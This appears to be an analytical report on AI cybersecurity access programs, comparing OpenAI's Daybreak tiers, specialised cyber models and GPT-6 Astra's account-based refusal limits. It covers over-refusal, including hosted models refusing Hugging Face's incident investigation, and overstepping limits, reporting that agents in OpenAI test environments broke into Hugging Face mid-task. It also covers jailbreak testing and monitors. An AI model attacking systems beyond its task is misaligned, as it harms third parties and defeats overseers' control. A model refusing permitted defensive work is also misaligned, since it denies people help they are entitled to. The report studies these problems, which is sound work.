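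Rules about API keys limit how long a stolen key is useful. If keys expired after seven days, the political hacker who used stolen keys for a month would have needed at least five in succession. A thief who can still see where a company stores its keys could take each new one, so expiry helps most after a one-time leak.

Defense Access will stop allowing API keys on 15 December. Anthropic recommends a system that gives a program short-lived credentials when it runs, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. Its instructions for the two higher tiers are inconsistent. The application checklist calls for organisations to replace keys every seven days, but the setup steps require administrators to turn keys off. Administrators should probably turn them off, since a workspace stays inactive until it meets the setup requirements.

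## OpenAI's Daybreak program and its less restricted models

OpenAI's trusted-access program, now called Daybreak, loosens the filters around its models for verified users, as Anthropic's program does. OpenAI also trains separate models to refuse fewer requests and gives them only to approved customers.

### How the program grew

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to a patch or to an attack. Restrictions meant for attackers had hindered honest users, so OpenAI let people prove their identity in return for fewer refusals. Teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

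In April OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered a small number of vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber. This version of GPT-5.4 refuses less security work and can search compiled programs for flaws without the source code, a task the filter on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still blocks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still decides who gets its most permissive models, though it says it wants to use objective criteria and automated checks.

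GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access, using a known flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server. The first boundary is therefore at writing an exploit, and the second is at using it on a real target. These boundaries are close to the limits set by Linder and colleagues' strict and permissive policies.

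Four days later OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security initiative that used the same three levels, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. In June OpenAI gave about 30 partners an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym, up from 81.8% for the preview version, according to CyberMaterial.

On 10 August OpenAI replaced the three levels with two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was released that day. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority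 for groups such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers.

### What users have to accept

To use Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan and pass an identity check. In April, the programmer Willison (2026) described the check as a photo of a government ID, processed by Persona, a company Anthropic also uses.

Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that its owner is present. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October. Passwords and codes sent by text or email no longer work on these accounts, so a criminal who tricks someone into revealing a password can't log in with it. The rule doesn't apply to organisations, which have their own security requirements. In May OpenAI let them confirm that their existing login system resisted phishing.

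Organisations applying for access describe their security team and the work they want to do. All users must agree to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI monitors use, and approval does not exempt anyone from data retention. As with Anthropic's checks, none of this proves that a user has permission to test a particular system. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

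Daybreak takes effect at an approved company only after an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users must then switch it on themselves. This is a sensible default because the company's programmers do plenty of work that doesn't need looser limits.

Customers may not resell their access or build it into a product that outsiders use. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) sets out an exception for approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can use the models in their security products and services. The partner keeps control of the model, agrees the limits of each job with the client and reviews the findings. A company that could never qualify for Daybreak Red can therefore still benefit from its models by paying a partner, though this won't help many hobbyists.

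### Two layers that can refuse

Two layers can stop a security request to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in August. The first is a set of filters outside the model. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes one that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and pauses the answer for a further check if it looks harmful. The second is the model's training to decline some requests, such as those to attack systems in real use.

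OpenAI can turn off the filters for chosen accounts without changing the model. Trained refusals are harder to remove for only some accounts because they are part of the model everyone uses. OpenAI has to either train the model to behave differently for different accounts or train another model. In the tiers it defined in August, Blue removed the filters and Red offered models with fewer trained refusals.

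OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It intended GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less often and to perform better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining several into one attack.

A developer could train a less restricted model with the reward formula that OpenAI used for GPT-5 and change only the written policy. If the new policy allowed exploits for verified testers, an answer with a working exploit would receive the highest reward instead of none, and the model would learn to give answers that GPT-5 was trained to withhold.

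### What the completion rates show

OpenAI measures the effect of the tiers with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It counts how often a model goes along with requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing chains of exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

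| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2%. The model still refused 98% of the requests, so its training is enough to explain nearly all of the refusals. The 1.5% rate alone could not show this, because strict filters around a model that would otherwise comply could have produced the same rate.

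The filters may still be useful. They can lower the completion rate only by blocking requests that the model would otherwise have answered, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered just 2.0% of requests without them. The filters blocked about a quarter of those, although this could be a handful of requests. If a jailbreak overcame the model's training, the filters might block many more.

These results seem to conflict with those of Saebo and colleagues, who traced nearly all refusals from closed-weight models to filters and fallbacks. The two studies used different requests, but both could be right even about the same ones. If the filter blocks a request first, an outside researcher can't see that the model would have refused it too. In OpenAI's React example, the default GPT-5.5 could return either a warning that the chat had been flagged or a polite refusal from the model. Counting visible blocks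 can therefore understate how often the model itself would refuse, and testing with the filters off can understate how useful they are.

The results mean that Daybreak Blue gives penetration testers almost no help with advanced exploits. Its benefit must come from easier requests that the filters block but the model would answer. The request for an exploit of the React flaw may have been one of these, since OpenAI said in May that trusted access reduces refusals by classifiers.

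The test includes no ordinary code audits, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate doesn't mean that it refuses to look for flaws in a user's code. Saebo and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question, since GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, refused almost none of their requests for analysis.

The completion rate also doesn't distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's over-refusal rate would be 98.5% if every request in the test came from a tester with permission. If every request came from a criminal, its under-refusal rate would be 1.5%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's would be 95.0%.

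One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a tool that gets around the prompts protecting stored secrets on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies, some of which keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its filters. A red team could use the tool to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a real intruder could use it too, so completing the request is a success only if OpenAI has given the model to the right people.

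### What GPT-5.6-Cyber found in real software

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and get past one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which fixed the problem and assigned it CVE-2026-15903.

OpenAI also reports at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and, in the kernel of another operating system, more than 400 that could give an attacker higher privileges. It did not name these products because it was still working on disclosure and repairs. This is the responsible choice, but it means outsiders could check only the Chrome finding.

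The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is good evidence that the model is useful to specialists. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the specialised training, because OpenAI did not report what GPT-5.6 Sol would have found with the same time and targets.

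OpenAI's benchmarks do compare the two models directly, and the results are mixed:

| Test | Task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal test of unknown flaws | Find new flaws in open-source code, prove them and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal test of discovery and reporting | Find flaws in a codebase, prove them and write a good report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
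| ExploitBench | Turn a V8 flaw into a full exploit with more of the browser's protections on | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-5.6-Cyber lost the reporting test, so Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* is wrong to say that the specialised model did best on every task. OpenAI thinks it lost because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, the gap between the models narrowed when OpenAI raised each model's step limit from 300 to 600.

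Of the four tests, the reporting test is the closest to a code audit, because an owner needs a clear explanation to repair a flaw. The general model may be the better choice for an audit, even for someone who can use both. An owner without access to Daybreak Red probably loses little, as long as the filters don't block the general model from doing the audit.

### What has changed since August

OpenAI released another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in early work on Firefox, the model found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high-severity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. Irregular tested both models and found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. As general models improve, a specialised model's main advantage may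 be that it refuses less often.

Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. OpenAI has opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every organisation in the Red tier, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

Daybreak Blue has become less useful for anyone who wants the newest models. In August, OpenAI said that Blue removed the system-level filters. OpenAI now promises only "reduced refusals", and only on some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and the other newest general models keep their standard safeguards for most Blue users. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so they must choose between a newer model with the usual limits and an older one with looser limits.

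Unverified users can ask the general models for secure code reviews and patches, which OpenAI lists among the intended uses of standard access. OpenAI also offers a Codex plugin that scans code, investigates findings and prepares patches for review, and it recommends applying for Blue or Red for security work outside the plugin. The owner of a small online shop may therefore not need either tier. It is less clear whether someone who wants to confirm that a flaw is real needs Blue, because OpenAI lists vulnerability triage under that tier.

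### Whether separate models are worth the risk

Cyber defenders want less restricted models. Many had complained of high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, and security researchers told OpenAI that even GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests.

OpenAI met this demand with separate models, so someone who gets past only the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol still faces the model's own refusals. If OpenAI had trained one permissive model for everyone and relied on filters to restrict unverified users, anyone who got past the filters could have used the permissive model. Similarly, a stolen Blue account is of little use to a criminal who wants advanced exploits, though it could help with easier ones.

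A stolen Red account is much more dangerous, because the thief gets a model that completed 95% of the requests in OpenAI's test. Strong login rules make such an account harder to steal, but API keys can also leak. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from networks it has approved, so a thief can't use a leaked key from other networks. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls a computer on the customer's network.

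It also doesn't stop an insider, who has a genuine account and works on an approved network. Administrators can limit how many employees have access, and OpenAI can look for suspicious activity. But a penetration tester's normal work looks a lot like an attack, so monitoring is likely to miss some misuse or flag many honest testers.

These risks matter more for exploits than for audits because the possible harm is greater. Suppose the added harm from one malicious customer is 1,000 times the benefit to one honest customer. One malicious customer in 1,000 would then cancel out the benefit to the other 999. If 1% of applicants were malicious, OpenAI's checks would have to reject more than nine in ten of the malicious ones for the program to do more good than harm. That seems achievable, since few criminals can pass as an established security company, but spies and insiders are harder to exclude.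 The checks could be less strict if attackers can do much of the same work with open-weight models, because the program would then add less harm.

An honest customer can also cause harm if their AI agent attacks systems outside the permitted targets. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but an agent trained to refuse less may be less likely to stop itself in a similar situation.

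OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into, and an attack on any of them counts as a violation. Riley reports that without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed none.

If each run is independent, a team that runs 100 such jobs has a 99.7% chance of at least one violation with the older model and about 7% with the newer one. The test was designed to provoke violations, so the risks in real assignments are probably lower. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can train a model to help with dangerous techniques and stay within limits on where to use them.

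OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and the wider release of GPT-5.6-Cyber on the same day. Most Red customers can't yet use GPT-6 Cyber, which stays within its limits far more reliably than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI recommends that customers run its security models in environments isolated from important systems and the open internet. It also encourages them to use a Codex mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

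Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the controls that matter are in the customer's own systems, not in the model. He is right about agents that stray from their task, because an agent can't attack a server it can't reach. But a malicious customer can remove those controls, so OpenAI still has to choose its customers carefully.

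## GPT-6 Astra and limits that vary with the account

OpenAI can vet the customers who get its specialised security models, but not everyone who uses its general ones. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that it believes can break into well-protected systems without human help. Astra's limits on security work depend on the account, and it refuses more requests from users OpenAI considers risky.

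### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous ability requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches the level if it meets either one:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
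- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new way to attack well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI may publicly release a model rated Critical once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The disasters it planned for include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Harm on this scale can make *H* very large even if few attackers succeed.

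### The evidence that Astra reached it

OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. They supervised the work for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Astra produced a working browser exploit in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers.

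Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the model may have memorized some old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from flaws published after Astra's training data ends. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of it, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model OpenAI released later in September.

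Irregular's tests are less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two. OpenAI was probably being cautious when it assigned the rating.

GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute ran these tests with Astra's safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so the results measure the model's capability rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

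### What an ordinary account can ask for

By default, Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. The owner of a small shop can therefore get a list of flaws with fixes, but not a test that demonstrates the flaws.

OpenAI measured how much of this work its models complete for standard users and for approved defenders in Daybreak Blue:

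| Task | Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs of concept | Standard | 5% | 2.4% |
| Writing proofs of concept | Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Testing systems as an attacker would | Standard | 8% | 7.4% |
| Testing systems as an attacker would | Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue barely helps with the most advanced offensive requests. Even with this access, Astra completes only 3.5% of them. Blue helps a great deal with proofs of concept, which maintainers need more often. But when OpenAI released Astra, it offered the looser limits only to a small group of testers, and most Blue users still have the standard limits.

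Daybreak Blue also raised the completion rate for vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100%, so standard users presumably don't always get this help. Saebo and colleagues' tests suggest that requests for analysis alone are rarely refused.

Filters outside the model also block "scaled agentic vulnerability research" for users without trusted access. Scale helps distinguish honest users from malicious ones because an owner usually has a few codebases to check, while a criminal looking for any available victim would want to scan thousands. The restriction doesn't stop a thief with one stolen codebase, and it obstructs honest researchers who scan open-source projects in bulk. OpenAI does not say how many projects count as "scaled".

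### A second refusal boundary

OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for particular accounts. When the boundary is on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI had already trained separate models that refuse less for approved customers. Astra is a single model trained to behave in two ways, so OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account without banning it or moving it to a weaker model.

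When monitoring these accounts, OpenAI also looks at more context, including earlier conversations, because attackers may split a plan into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's list of threats includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products, but monitoring one account more closely won't reveal what its owner does with another.

OpenAI gives no examples of security requests that Astra allows under the standard boundary but refuses under the stricter one. A plain audit could be one such request. A request to repair a flaw the user has already identified is more clearly defensive, so a sensible version of the stricter boundary would still allow it.

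### How OpenAI assesses accounts

When an account reaches certain risk thresholds in OpenAI's monitoring, automated systems, and sometimes a person, review it more closely. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and for requests that escalate towards harm. In cybersecurity, it may also act against repeated attempts to chain exploits or to research vulnerabilities at scale.

OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, removing access to the most advanced abilities, or suspending or banning the account. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the others.

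OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, the weight of each signal, how many accounts it has restricted or how long a restriction lasts. It also doesn't say how it treats a new account with no history. Some details that could help attackers appear only in a fuller internal report. An attacker who knew the thresholds could stay just below them, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't extend to the number of restricted accounts or the share that OpenAI later clears, since neither would help anyone avoid detection.

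### Why a rough signal can still help

Suppose that 10,000 people send the same dual-use request and 100 of them are malicious. OpenAI's assessment has flagged 60% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the honest ones. With these invented figures, the best policy differs greatly between the two groups:

| Accounts | Malicious | Honest | Refusing is better if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 99 × *B* |
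| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 3.3 × *B* |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 243 × *B* |

If *H* is 50 times *B*, helping everyone is worth 9,900*B* − 100 × 50*B*, or 4,900*B*. Refusing only the flagged accounts raises this to 7,702*B*, even though about 77% of the people refused are honest. OpenAI can therefore be justified in setting stricter limits on some accounts even if most of them belong to honest users.

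Varying limits by account works only if honest users who send this kind of request trigger few flags. Vulnerability research at scale is one of OpenAI's warning signs, but many bug bounty hunters do it for a living. Suppose 1% of the users who send these requests are malicious, and the assessment flags 60% of them and 40% of the honest bug hunters. Only about 1.5% of the flagged accounts would then be malicious, so it would make little sense to treat those accounts differently. OpenAI should therefore measure how often it flags honest security researchers in particular.

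### Mistakes, appeals and privacy

OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Its main remedy is trusted access. The system card describes no way to appeal a risk assessment. Applying for trusted access is a poor substitute because the user has to prove their identity, OpenAI does not have to reconsider its original decision, and even approval might not loosen Astra's limits.

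OpenAI also doesn't promise to tell users when it has applied the stricter boundary to them. A user who isn't told may conclude that Astra refuses everyone's audit requests and stop asking. But telling every flagged user would alert attackers, who could then open new accounts. OpenAI could at least tell people who have verified their identity, since they would find it harder to start again under another name.

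A separate monitor can interrupt honest work when it detects signs that Astra is exceeding the user's instructions, such as by deleting data nobody asked it to delete. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can sometimes review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt long agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Monitoring across conversations also reduces users' privacy, because OpenAI has to connect what a user asked on different days to detect a plan spread over a week. The company says its monitor for misaligned behaviour respects zero-retention agreements. As a result, it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task. OpenAI gives no similar explanation of how it assesses the risk of accounts with these agreements. Without stored conversations, clearing an honest user of suspicion may be harder.

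### How OpenAI measured both kinds of error

In the best-known result on under-refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without their outside filters, so the results reflect training alone.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks to defeat its earlier models. An attacker who targeted Astra might do better. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. These attacks were still fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also ran attacks that adapted to the model's answers, and reports that Astra resisted these better than earlier models did.

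On ordinary security requests, Astra's safety changed much less. OpenAI scores each response from 0 (clearly against policy) to 1 (safe and allowed):

| Source of requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Invented agent tasks | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Agent tasks modelled on real use | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra did slightly worse on real chats and slightly better on the more realistic agent tasks, so its main improvement is in resisting deliberate attacks.

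Outside testers also attacked the whole system, including its filters. Four private organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though OpenAI told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had more information than the outside testers, including the model's private reasoning, did find new ways to get help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

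None of these tests measures over-refusal. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, scores high on jailbreak tests partly because it refuses too much. Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks and the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%, but this doesn't show that Luna is better at recognising attacks.

One OpenAI chart covers both errors, plotting how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI calls Astra's result a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that neither measure got worse and at least one got better. But the chart is part of the card's general safety tests, and OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention cybersecurity. That makes it weak evidence about code audits, especially since OpenAI deliberately made Astra's limits on security work stricter than the company would like.

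A better report on cybersecurity might look like OpenAI's biology results, which measure both safety and unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra's safety score for dual-use biology prompts rose from 0.911 to 0.970, while its score for not refusing benign ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a similar trade-off. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

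The closest equivalent for cybersecurity is the completion rates for defensive tasks, which are useful but don't include requests from honest users whom OpenAI wrongly flagged. OpenAI also gives a safety score for the stricter biology boundary but none for the stricter cybersecurity one. A good test would send the same honest audit requests under both cybersecurity boundaries and count how many more Astra refused under the stricter one.

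### From the launch to GPT-6.2

Before the release, OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Some of this friction comes from over-refusals, which block work that the policy allows. The rest comes from the launch policy itself. When Astra refuses to write a harmless crash test for a maintainer, it follows the policy, so the refusal doesn't count as an error, but it hinders the maintainer as much as an over-refusal would. An over-refusal rate for Astra would therefore understate how much the safeguards hinder honest users.

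GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, gave Blue users an alternative with looser limits. OpenAI rated it below Critical. It scored 66.3% on a test of finding flaws in browser software, while Astra scored 85.4%. On OpenAI's test of exploiting recent flaws, it scored about a sixth as high as Astra. An approved defender who uses GPT-6 Sol therefore keeps most of Astra's ability to find flaws, but a thief who steals the account gets much less help with exploits.

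On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work. Within eleven weeks, Critical ability was no longer limited to OpenAI's most powerful model but was also present in one meant for routine use, so mistakes in its safeguards could now affect many more people.

The known change to refusals probably made the models more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. He approves of the company's openness about this and notes that the adjustment only partly fixed the problem.

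The clearest published example of weaker refusals comes from biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with its filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version refused when the filters were on, so the failure appeared only in tests without them. Filters could hide weak refusals in cybersecurity in the same way.

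## Security teams refused help during attacks

When a filter blocks a code audit, the code's owner can usually reword the request, try another tool or wait for approval. A security team investigating a break-in may not have time for that. In July 2026, leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigate a break-in.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company noticed the intrusion with help from language models, which it uses to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts. The team then wanted to use AI agents on a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage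 from decoys.

The team first sent this work to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face complains that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models at the time. In *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, Antipov (2026) reports that the company named Claude Opus and Claude Fable in a later analysis, and that they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit almost like using it. If both refused, Anthropic's usual fallback from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

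The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The team used AI agents to finish an analysis in hours that usually takes days.

### Whether the delay did harm

Hugging Face reports no harm from the refusals and doesn't say how much time it lost by switching. The delay could have mattered, because an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until someone identifies and cancels them. Hugging Face reduced this risk by also replacing credentials that it hadn't confirmed were stolen.

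Switching to GLM-5.2, which ran on Hugging Face's own servers, also kept the attack data and the credentials in the log inside the company. A careful team might have chosen a local model for that reason even if no filter had blocked its requests.

Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag its account. His conclusion is stronger than that of the disclosure, which says that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before.

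### Why evidence of an attack triggers a filter

A log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack, so a filter that looks for dangerous text in the request will tend to block it. But Hugging Face wanted a timeline and a list of passwords to change, which would help an attacker very little. Yuan and colleagues' approach of scoring the answer instead of classifying the prompt would therefore suit this work better.

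An attacker could still paste in another group's exploit code, call it evidence and ask how to get it working. A model could summarise what the code did and which systems it reached, but decline to repair or improve it. Investigators would lose little from that restriction, at least in routine cases.

The block may not have been an over-refusal, because Anthropic may not have meant to allow this work for unverified users. Its verification program now covers incident response, but the July version did not include Fable, and Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied. Even a two-day review is slow during a break-in, so security teams have to apply before they need help unless the developer offers a faster route in emergencies.

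### What Cisco Talos and OpenCode add

Bianco (2026), writing for Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, argues in *The safety penalty* that defenders lose time when a model refuses legitimate work, such as untangling deliberately obscured malware or explaining how an exploit works. He calls this lost time, which analysts spend doing the work by hand, the "safety penalty". His main example is Hugging Face, where he says the switch delayed the response. He describes no refusal during an incident at Talos, so his article is informed opinion about a likely problem rather than a second case of it.

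*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) describes the October breach at OpenCode, a popular open-source tool for programming with AI agents. It mentions no model that refused to help anyone respond, so this is not a second case either. Intruders reportedly got into an old system that the company was retiring and may have taken API keys that customers had stored there for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's Console, a service that lets teams share access to models.

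FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) describes customers harmed by what others did with their accounts. One lost $400 overnight, and another received a bill of more than $1,700 for a single day. Google Cloud completely shut down a third victim's production account because the sudden activity triggered its fraud controls. This resembles a model refusing to help a security team, because an automated safeguard reacted to a thief's behaviour and cut off the victim.

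A developer that adjusts an account's limits based on its history could make the same kind of mistake. If a thief uses a stolen key for attacks, the developer may tighten the account's limits just when its owner needs help responding to the theft.

### What a few published refusals can prove

Hugging Face's account is good evidence that the failure happens. The filters reacted to material that any log of a serious attack would contain, so they would probably also have blocked other teams that submitted similar logs in July.

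A published account can't establish how often models refuse to help security teams during attacks. A team that gets the help it wants has little reason to publish the fact, and a team that is refused may not want to disclose the break-in. Campbell and colleagues' student competition produced refusal rates, but for models from 2024. To get a current rate for real incidents, someone would have to count all the requests that security teams made during them, including the ones that models answered.

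Published complaints contain even less information about the attacks that the same filters stopped, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal doesn't write about it and the intended victim never finds out. Anthropic can count misuse of its own models, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that capable attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. A developer that sees fewer attackers after tightening its filters therefore can't tell whether they gave up or switched to other models.

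### What vulnerability researchers told journalists

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, TechCrunch published an article about how safeguards hinder professional vulnerability researchers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, even in the trusted-access programs. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), he thinks this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) adds that the same request might get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal, depending on the day.

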